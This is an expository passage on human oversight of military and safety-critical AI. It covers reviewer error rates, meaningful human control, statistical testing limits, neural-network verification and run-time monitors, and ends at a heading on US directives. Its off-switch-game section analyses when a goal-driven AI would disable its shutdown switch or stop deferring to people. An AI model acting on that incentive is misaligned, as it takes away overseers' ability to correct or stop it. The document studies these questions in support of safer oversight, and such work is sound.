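Take p = 5 per cent. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 1 per cent of cases wrong, and one who catches 20 per cent leaves 4 per cent. With 1,000 recommendations a day, the system makes 50 errors, of which the better reviewer lets 10 through and the worse one 40. The system and the screen are identical in both cases, so somebody has to measure d before claiming that review makes the system safe. (Experiments on supervisors, which have their own section, supply such measurements.)

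An average value of d can still mislead. Suppose 45 of the 50 errors are obvious and the other 5 involve ambulances. A reviewer who catches 40 of the obvious errors but none involving ambulances has a d of 80 per cent, despite missing all the errors that matter most.

If 1,000 recommendations arrive each day and ten reviewers are on duty round the clock, they have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each recommendation. This allows for no breaks and requires at least thirty people working eight-hour shifts. If the unit has only ten reviewers, each working eight hours, the time falls to 4.8 minutes. Recommendations also tend to come in bursts. If half of the day's recommendations arrive within two hours, ten reviewers on duty have 2.4 minutes for each, at a time when the situation is probably changing fastest.

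### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately control decisions about lethal force and therefore be morally responsible for them. According to Madison and colleagues, the idea assumes that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and also for a person to press a button because a computer indicates they should, without clear awareness of what is going on.

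"Meaningful" was too vague for engineers to build to, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to turn it into design requirements. They began with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. A person who sees good reason to help a stranger in the street, but cannot go out because of a severe fear of open spaces, lacks this control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous system as part of the way its users decide, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they called tracking and tracing.

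Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The test, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is whether the system would have responded differently if the facts had been different. Suppose a targeting system correctly reports that there are no children at a site. It passes only if it would have reported children had they been there. A system that always reports "no children" might be right on most days, but it fails the test. The drone program with only two labels also fails, because it labels an army vehicle "military" whether or not the law protects it.

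Tracing requires that people can trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens but is responsible for having chosen to drink. With complex systems, the chain includes several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with automatic collision avoidance, which pilots follow by default in a split-second emergency but can override. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the system will allow the right action. If a crash happens because the designers made the right action impossible, and the pilot could not have known, responsibility moves back to the designers.

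On this account, putting a person in the loop does not guarantee control, because that person may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process. The system also need not always follow the operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. A system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals.

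The theory is more useful for finding what a system lacks than for certifying that it is complete. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about which moral reasons are "relevant", and they leave open how reliably a system must respond to those reasons. Tracking also overlaps with validity and reliability. The five practical conditions remain necessary because a system could track the right reasons in every case so far and still give no one a way to stop it in the next one.

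### The off-switch game

So far the machine has simply stopped when a person pressed the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that pursues goals would have an incentive to leave the switch working. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off.

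In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to produce the most value for the human, but it is uncertain how much value the action has.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

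0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If a perfect judge can veto the action, the bad cases become worth 0 and the good ones go ahead:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting therefore gains 4. The human's decision gives the robot information it did not have. The paper proves that a robot of this kind never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

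Real judges make mistakes. If the judge errs with probability e, vetoing good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the judge tosses a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the robot would do better to act at once. The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. When good and bad outcomes are equally large, waiting is better only if the judge errs less often than the robot would by acting alone.

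Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a kinder model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action of value U is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how poor the judge is. With β = 5, the judge errs in about 12 per cent of cases when the action is worth +10 or −10, but in about 45 per cent when it is worth +1 or −1. A judge who makes many small mistakes may therefore still be worth consulting about large ones.

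The same reasoning can favour removing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and consider it irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up to *The Off-Switch Game*, restates the result as a fine balance, in which a robot has less incentive to leave the switch alone if it is too certain about what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

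This makes overconfidence dangerous. If the robot believes that its action is good with probability 0.99, it will defer only to a judge who errs less than 1 per cent of the time, even if its belief is badly wrong. The game therefore supports human control only for machines whose uncertainty is realistic, so control requires calibration, as reliability does. The drone program only labels vehicles, so it has no such incentives. The game matters more for agents that can plan and change their own permissions, though it does not show how to give a real system the goal it assumes.

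### People may be too slow

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that he hoped a planned space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile separates into decoys and several munitions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That would be too little time for a 14.4-minute review of the decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that direct human control is difficult when an enemy jams the radio link or when a swarm contains more robots than there are people to operate them.

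The off-switch game can include the loss from waiting. If waiting loses 3 points, a perfect judge in the example adds 1 point instead of 4, and deferring is better than acting alone only while the judge's error rate is below 10 per cent. If waiting loses 5 points, even a perfect judge isn't worth consulting.

The usual reply is that people can decide in advance when an interceptor may fire and at what. This works fairly well for missile defence, because few harmless objects behave like a hypersonic missile, but less well in a town, where whether someone is a fighter or a bystander may depend on something that happened a minute ago. ARI accepts that speed is a serious argument for autonomy, but warns that proposals now extend autonomous targeting from tightly constrained air defence to ground operations and cities.

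Commanders can also choose a slower pace. If new software raises the number of recommendations from 100 to 1,000 a day without new reviewers, the shortage of time comes from a decision that somebody could reverse. But slowing down doesn't work against an enemy who attacks faster than people can think. A commander without narrow limits to rely on then has to choose between unreviewed errors and a greater risk of defeat.

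### People may be less accurate than the machine

A reviewer who performs worse than the system may do harm by overruling it. American transport policy has partly accepted this. Firlej and Taeihagh contrast the Pentagon, whose directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement, with the Department of Transportation, whose 2018 guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed that a human driver was necessary. Supporters of driverless cars expect large benefits from removing the driver.

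A human reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still be useful if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 40 of these but also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones. The reviewer is then right in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with the system's 95 per cent. But review has cut the number of wrong actions from 50 to 10, while adding 95 missed opportunities. This reduces total harm if a wrong action is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a missed one. That is very likely true of a strike on a vehicle that could be a family car, but it may not be true of emergency braking, where a missed action can also kill.

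The objection that a program is more accurate than its operator depends on the test labels used to measure accuracy. If those labels treat every army lorry as military, the program is marked correct when it mislabels a convoy of army lorries carrying flour, and an operator who rejects the label is marked wrong. The objection is therefore strongest where the requirement is simple and settled, and weakest where the requirement may be wrong.

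### Approval can shift blame without giving control

An operator with ten seconds, a small picture and a commander who wants results will approve most of what appears on the screen. If a strike then kills civilians, the record shows that a person approved it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system that somebody else designed, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply the idea to a driver who suddenly has to take over on the motorway, and conclude that the driver was never in control.

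Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar conclusion from criminal law, where responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming an operator who lacked these may be unfair and would be difficult to enforce in court. The sensible response is either to give operators the five things they need or to hold responsible the people who withheld them. Removing the operator would end the unfair blame but would not fix the system's errors.

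Critics of military AI testified in Washington on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, said that an approval button does not demonstrate human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the hearing's wider message that human approval may not be enough. The witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* include human rights groups, a think tank and a university ethics centre, but nobody representing the armed forces or a manufacturer. They made an argument about what counts as control and gave no measurement of how often approval fails.

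The US government agrees with its critics on this point, however. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes would exercise little, if any, judgement. The delegation added that automation can itself put human judgement into practice. That view puts the emphasis on design and testing, whereas critics want the operator's review to be genuine. The better remedy depends largely on how many serious faults remain after design and testing, because an operator's judgement is most valuable for catching faults that the designers missed.

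### Oversight rules can make a flawed system acceptable

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose an agency would refuse to buy a system that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. The seller points out that a person will review every recommendation. The agency assumes that reviewers will catch 80 per cent of the errors, so it expects a 1 per cent error rate and approves the purchase. If reviewers catch only 20 per cent, the actual error rate is 4 per cent, and the agency has bought a system it would have rejected without the oversight rule.

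This shows that a promise of review is a poor reason to deploy a system. The agency still has a reason to keep the reviewers, since without them the error rate would return to 5 per cent. A better rule would require the agency to measure d with its own staff, at the pace of real work, before buying the system, and to reject it if the remaining error rate is too high. The agency would also have to repeat the measurement after deployment, because reviewers who catch most errors in the first week may not do so a year later.

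## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

An agency that wants to know how many errors its reviewers catch, or how many its system makes, has to run trials and count. The number of trials needed depends on how rare the errors are supposed to be. A few hundred trials can show that a program errs less than once in a hundred uses. No practical number of trials can show that a system meets the failure rates regulators expect of an airliner. Engineers then need other support, such as knowledge of how the system works, a mathematical proof, or a simpler system that takes over if the first fails.

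### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials do not influence each other. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A system with a high p would rarely manage a long clean run, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. Statisticians usually rule out any value at which the run would have happened less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

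(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The "rule of three" gives 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability after n trials without a failure. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.3 per cent. The true probability may be far lower, but if it were higher, the chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure would be less than one in twenty.

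The drone team wanted to limit errors on marked ambulances to 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the program would have to label 30,000 ambulances without a mistake, which is probably more than the team could find. If the program got all 72,000 of the team's pictures right, the upper bound on its error rate for the whole collection would be about 1 in 24,000. But each combination of vehicle, road, sun and trees has only 50 pictures, and 50 correct answers give an upper bound of only 6 per cent. A program that misread one vehicle in twenty on wet gravel under trees would still have about one chance in thirteen of passing that part of the test.

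A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. A program with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, will make at least one error in 3,000 trials about 78 per cent of the time. Testers can allow for one error, but then need about 4,700 trials to reach the same bound. Allowing for two errors takes about 6,300.

### A billion hours without failure

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 3/t on the failure rate after t hours without a failure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) explains that in aviation, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of all aircraft of that type. This works out at about one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone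 would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one aircraft, or 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give a figure of around 115,000 years, because they use a weaker standard from a 1993 article by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible, then after t hours without failure the chance of another s hours without failure is

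t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. A billion clean hours would therefore give only even odds of getting through the next billion.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also showed that testing two separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates does not avoid the problem, because establishing that the programs fail independently takes about as many tests as the method was meant to save. If each program fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million uses. But suppose the programs fail only in thick fog, which occurs in one use in 1,000, and that in fog each independently fails 10 per cent of the time. Each still fails once in 10,000 uses overall, but both fail together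 once in 100,000, a thousand times as often as if all their failures were independent.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The public may also demand that automated cars be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths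 a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, when the country had about 3,200 traffic deaths in all. Showing that automated cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

A company running 300,000 simulators in real time could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about 14 months, but the result would bound only failures in the simulator. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends simulation for finding rare failures and for testing scenes too dangerous to stage. It also warns that a simulator may omit a real-world feature that matters to the model, and that live tests usually cover too few conditions to reveal the omission.

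### Updates, learning and enemies

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions match operating conditions, and that the system does not change. An AI system in military service can easily violate all three.

A drone camera that takes 25 pictures a second will take 15,000 of one parked lorry in ten minutes. A tester who counts them as 15,000 trials gets a bound of 1 in 5,000 on the error rate, although the pictures amount to little more than one trial. Counting vehicles instead of pictures helps, but fifty lorries of the same model, in one convoy and in the same weather and light, are still not fifty independent trials.

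Bloomfield and Rushby explain that for test conditions to match those of use, testers must draw cases at random from the "operational profile", the mix of situations the system will face. They must also know the right answer in every case. The drone team would need to know next year's mix of weather, traffic and fighting. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that even minor changes in the data can significantly affect a learned model, so a rough match may not be good enough.

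Engineers can test an airframe with fewer cases because it usually behaves between two test points much as it does at those points. According to the Department of Defense, they also know from physics where this stops being true, for instance near the speed of sound. A learned model's output can change abruptly anywhere in its range, and usually no theory predicts where.

Updates break the assumption that the system stays unchanged. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between military hardware, which armed forces buy on a cycle of decades, and AI models, which must change within days or hours. Suppose the drone team wants to show fewer than one serious failure in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours of flight without one. If it retrains the model every week, each drone can test a version for at most 168 hours, so the team needs 18 drones flying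 continuously to finish before the next update. With daily updates it needs 125. After a small update to ordinary software, it is often reasonable to keep relying on most of the old evidence, because a reviewer can see which lines changed and what depends on them. Retraining, however, can alter every number in a network. A system that learns in service is even harder to test, because it keeps changing after testing ends.

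An enemy who adapts is the most serious problem for the statistics, because the rule of three assumes that failures occur at random. Suppose one disguise in 10,000 makes the program label a missile launcher "civilian". Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and it would hardly matter if disguises turned up at random. But an enemy who finds that disguise will use it on every launcher, raising the program's error rate on launchers from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent. No number of failure-free random trials can put a limit on the error rate against such an enemy. Testers can search for weaknesses as an enemy would, and finding one is valuable, but if they find none, an enemy still might.

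### What knowledge of the design can add

Airliners do fly with failure rates close to the target, so regulators must be relying on more than test hours, largely on how engineers designed, reviewed and analysed the system. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with testing. A Bayesian method begins with a probability for each possibility and revises it as evidence comes in. In the conservative version, engineers supply only one or two starting probabilities that they can justify, and make the least favourable assumption about everything else.

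Suppose engineers who have examined a system are 95 per cent confident that it contains no dangerous fault. If it does contain one, they have no idea how often the fault will cause a failure, so the method picks the failure rate λ that makes the prediction worst. After n hours without failure, the chance of another m hours without failure is then at least the smallest value that

[0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ(n + m))] / [0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn)]

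takes for any λ. If m equals n, the answer is 98.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for testers who know nothing about the system. If m is ten times n, it is about 96 per cent, compared with 9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly say that n clean hours can support confidence in about another 10n.

They combine this with a second idea, called bootstrapping. In its first year, a new aircraft type may need only 100,000 safe hours rather than a billion, because few aircraft are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing would support that. A safe first year then supports a longer claim for a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, though he accepts it where engineers start with justified confidence. He also points out that it exposes early users to more risk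 than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but argue that the practice is ethical as long as the early risk is already tolerable.

The gain depends entirely on the starting confidence. If the engineers are only 50 per cent confident that the system has no dangerous fault, the guaranteed chance of another 10n hours without failure drops from 96 to about 60 per cent. For the drone program, the starting figure is zero, since everybody expects it to make two false "military" labels a day. The team could apply the method to a rarer and worse kind of failure, but it would need a reason other than good test results to believe that the network is free of that fault, because the method would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

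### What it means to verify a neural network

Mathematical proof could provide such a reason. To verify a neural network is to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including all the inputs that nobody has tried. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verification program, puts the task in this form:

F(x) > 0 for all x in B

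B is a "box" that sets a lowest and highest value for each input. F is a formula that contains the network, and the property holds if F is positive. In the terms used earlier, B belongs to the assumptions φ and F > 0 is the requirement ψ.

A tiny example shows the method. Many artificial neurons compute max(0, x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Take

F(x) = 1.5 + max(0, x) − x

for x between −2 and 2. The verifier first looks for a value that F cannot fall below. The middle term is at least 0 and the last subtracts at most 2, so F is at least −0.5. This doesn't settle the matter, so the verifier splits the box in two. Between −2 and 0 it finds that F is at least 1.5, which proves that half. Between 0 and 2 it gets −0.5 again and splits once more. Between 0 and 1, and between 1 and 2, F is at least 0.5. The proof is complete after three pieces, and it covers infinitely many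 values of x.

Real verifiers calculate tighter bounds than these and process tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes doubles with each input whose range is halved. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 boxes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving all their ranges would give 2 to the power of 3,072 boxes, so a verifier has to select carefully which ranges to split.

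The best-known example with five inputs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table of advice of over two gigabytes, and they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes. The inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. The outputs score five pieces of advice: no action, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues tried to prove that the networks had the properties they should have. One was that a network must never advise "no action" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They proved most of the properties, and for one they found an input that violated it, which is also useful because engineers can examine that case.

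### How far verifiers had got by 2026

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Researchers now try to verify much larger networks, and they compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions in total. The 2026 sets still include ACAS Xu, but also VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about which the organisers posed 18 questions.

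The organisers set problems of these sizes, and a tool that runs out of time gets no points. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports completed proofs on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Network size is of little use in judging a proof without knowing which property was proved. Most proofs about image classifiers concern robustness, meaning that the label of a given picture will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small limit. Such a proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it, and does not show that the original label was right.

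Engineers can specify more ambitious properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities they understand. "Close, straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for distance, direction and heading. The drone team cannot do the same for "every picture that contains an ambulance", since nobody knows how to define that set in terms of pixel brightness. Such a definition would itself identify ambulances, making the neural network largely unnecessary. Faster computers will not remove this limit, because it concerns what people can specify. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that safety engineers really want accurate perception rather than robustness.

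Proof is more promising for other problems in the 2026 competition. These include proving that a physical system controlled by a network settles down instead of swinging out of control, and verifying networks that help run power grids. A revised format also lets researchers state properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. Proof is still far out of reach for language models. The Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, and notes that this is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

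People also have to trust the verifier. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a network on a real chip may cross a boundary that it was proved never to cross. Ladner and colleagues found no general solution, so they kept the software versions constant to make borderline answers at least repeatable. They also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, which suggests how much damage one false proof can do. The tool that came second in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months, mainly with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. A high score in these tests is good evidence that the tool works, but not proof.

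### Run-time assurance

When nobody can prove that a network will always behave well, engineers can try to catch its failures as it runs. Run-time assurance does this by placing a monitor between the AI and the machinery it controls. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that engineers have since applied this architecture to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

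Take an AI pilot that must keep an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted area. The arrangement works in four steps:

1. The AI, which nobody trusts, proposes a steering command.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed from an ordinary navigation system.
3. A switching rule decides whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft inside if the AI flew on for another moment. If so, the command goes through.
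4. If not, a simple autopilot, which engineers have verified, takes over and turns the aircraft away.

The switching rule has to act early enough for the fallback to turn the aircraft before it reaches the boundary. At 50 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, the aircraft turns in a circle with a radius of about 440 metres, so it needs that much room if the boundary is straight ahead. If switching takes a second and the position may be wrong by 20 metres, the fallback must take over at least 510 metres from the boundary. A wind of 10 metres a second towards the boundary would carry the aircraft about 150 metres further during the manoeuvre. If the designers forgot the wind, the aircraft would cross the boundary even though every component met its specification.

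This arrangement greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to deal with one such command in a million. A dangerous command then gets through once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a dangerous command from the AI and 3 million challenges to the monitor and fallback without a failure would support these two figures. Testing the whole system directly would take 3 billion failure-free hours. The monitor and fallback are also simple enough to analyse. But the one-in-a-million rate has to hold when the AI fails, and the navigation system may be performing poorly at the same time. For the same reason, the fallback should not be a copy of the primary software. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is faults shared by identical copies and the usual defence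 is to use systems with different designs.

A Department of Defense guidebook lists what testers must check in a system that switches from an AI model to a fallback when a monitor finds the model unreliable. The monitor must recognise in real time when the model is unreliable, for example because the input lies outside the training data or because a tiny change in it would alter the output. The system must switch in time, both to the fallback and back to the model, and the fallback must do the job adequately. If the fallback is a person, testers must also examine that person's attention, fatigue and response time. According to the guidebook, the combined system can fail in ways that none of its parts would alone.

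### When a machine should overrule the pilot

A monitor can overrule a person as well as an AI. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of their height. To prevent this, the US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it can recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and he survived.

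The pilot was unconscious and would have died under a rule that a human must always have the last word. He had no information, time or means to intervene, so the collision-avoidance system took away no control that he still had. The requirement to avoid the ground is also hardly in dispute, because practically no pilot wants to hit it. Mountains stay in place and are not camouflaged. The designers gave avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot priority over preventing collisions, so the system waits until a pilot would almost certainly have acted, and a conscious pilot can still override it.

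These conditions are unusual. When a sensor gave a false reading, software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and the US regulator grounded the aircraft in 2019. A system that overruled an operator who refused to confirm a "military" label would be in a worse position than either, because it would have no terrain map to check against and the operator might know about the flour lorries.

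### The case against trusting the model itself

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system. In ordinary engineering, the rest of the confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of what the system does, how it does it and in what surroundings. Developers of learned models lack that understanding because nobody can read a trained network as they would a program. They therefore have no justified starting confidence for the Bayesian method to work with. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that confidence in a critical system must rest on components other than the learned model.

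They propose surrounding the AI with guards, as in run-time assurance, and trusting the AI as little as possible. This works well for the aircraft that must stay in its area, because ordinary navigation can establish its position. It is harder for a self-driving car, because a guard can calculate whether a manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian only if the pedestrian has been detected, and the car needs AI to detect pedestrians. In the last few seconds before the Uber crash in Arizona, the software classified the victim in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never determined where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same perception would have had the same faulty information.

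Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers of protection. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal running, a second system that keeps the plant within limits, and a third that shuts it down. A car could likewise have a main AI system, a separately designed AI system dedicated to safety, and a simple emergency brake built without AI. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake, which cannot distinguish a box from a boulder, would stop the car violently. The middle system could detect an unidentified object earlier and change lanes. It need not be very reliable, because it only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operating conditions into small, easily recognised parts, such as slow traffic and open motorway, each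 with its own emergency guard.

Researchers in verification can object that proof does not require understanding. Katz and colleagues could not interpret the ACAS Xu networks, but still proved that the networks would never give certain advice. The objection is a good one for small networks with meaningful inputs, where "infeasible" is probably too strong a word. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that proofs about networks usually rule out particular faults and fall well short of showing that all of a network's behaviour is correct. They acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it some way from what a safety argument needs.

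Nobody claims that a single pilot errs only once in a billion hours, so the fairly short tests used to license pilots and drivers, who are opaque too, don't have to establish such a rate. Airlines reach their safety record by supporting each pilot with a second pilot, warning systems and air traffic control, and much the same remedy applies to AI.

Koopman doubts that anyone can give a watertight argument that a car is safe in an open world that nobody can fully predict. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers can state what they do not know as residual risks and monitor those risks while the system is in use. This is more honest, but it does not protect against a danger that nobody has thought of.

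How much of this applies depends on the failure rate a task requires. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing may be enough for modest claims, such as one failure in 1,000 uses, if its assumptions hold. The drone program's limit on false "military" labels is of that order, but its limit for ambulances is much stricter, and an ordinary guard without AI could not recognise an ambulance in the picture. The team might get round this by having ordinary software check a list of ambulance positions from the medical services, at least for ambulances that report where they are.

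### When stopping is not safe

Every guard needs something safe to switch to. A train that detects a fault can usually halt, which delays passengers but keeps them safe. Engineers call this a safe failure. But a car that brakes hard in a tunnel or on a motorway may cause the collision that the braking was meant to prevent. Even a nuclear plant, the standard example of a system with a shutdown button, needs care after shutdown, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite Fukushima to show how complex that care can be.

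An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If its AI pilot fails over the sea, the fallback system has to fly it to a runway and land it, perhaps after two hours in bad weather. The fallback therefore needs many of the AI's abilities, and engineers have to verify all of them to the standard they could not reach for the AI. Designers can make this easier by having the fallback abandon the mission, since a system that only has to fly to the nearest safe airfield is much simpler than one that must complete a patrol. The simpler system still needs fuel, working controls and a way to determine its position, and if enemy jamming caused the AI to fail, it may also have cut off the fallback's satellite navigation.

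Weapons and warning systems pose a different difficulty, because their failure to act can also kill people. An interceptor that locks itself when its monitor raises an alarm will not shoot down an airliner by mistake, but it will not stop an incoming missile either. When the drone program stops labelling in fog, it no longer mislabels buses, but troops who have come to rely on it lose their warning of armoured vehicles. The team has to decide in advance who will watch the road in fog and ensure it has enough people to do so.

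## What military and civil rules require

Someone must decide in advance who takes over when the drone program stops labelling in fog, how many errors an operator must catch and what error rate is acceptable. Armed forces and regulators have written rules about such decisions. The rules show what institutions demand, but not whether anyone complies. Many name a property such as reliability without setting a number for it.

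### Which version of the American directive applies

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that month about the risks of a rapid rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

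The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new four-star headquarters for drones but does not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon may still have issued one without publishing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the defence secretary must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, but the notice may not be public.

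Any new version will have to be consistent with the memorandum, which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This is the standard engineering definition without the time interval, so a drone that works for an hour and one that works for a year could both qualify. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is close to what Russell and colleagues mean by control, except that the definition does not require people to do the monitoring. The memorandum sets no failure rate. It ordered officials to submit standard test methods by 3 October 2026, but some may be classified.

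### What Directive 3000.09 demands

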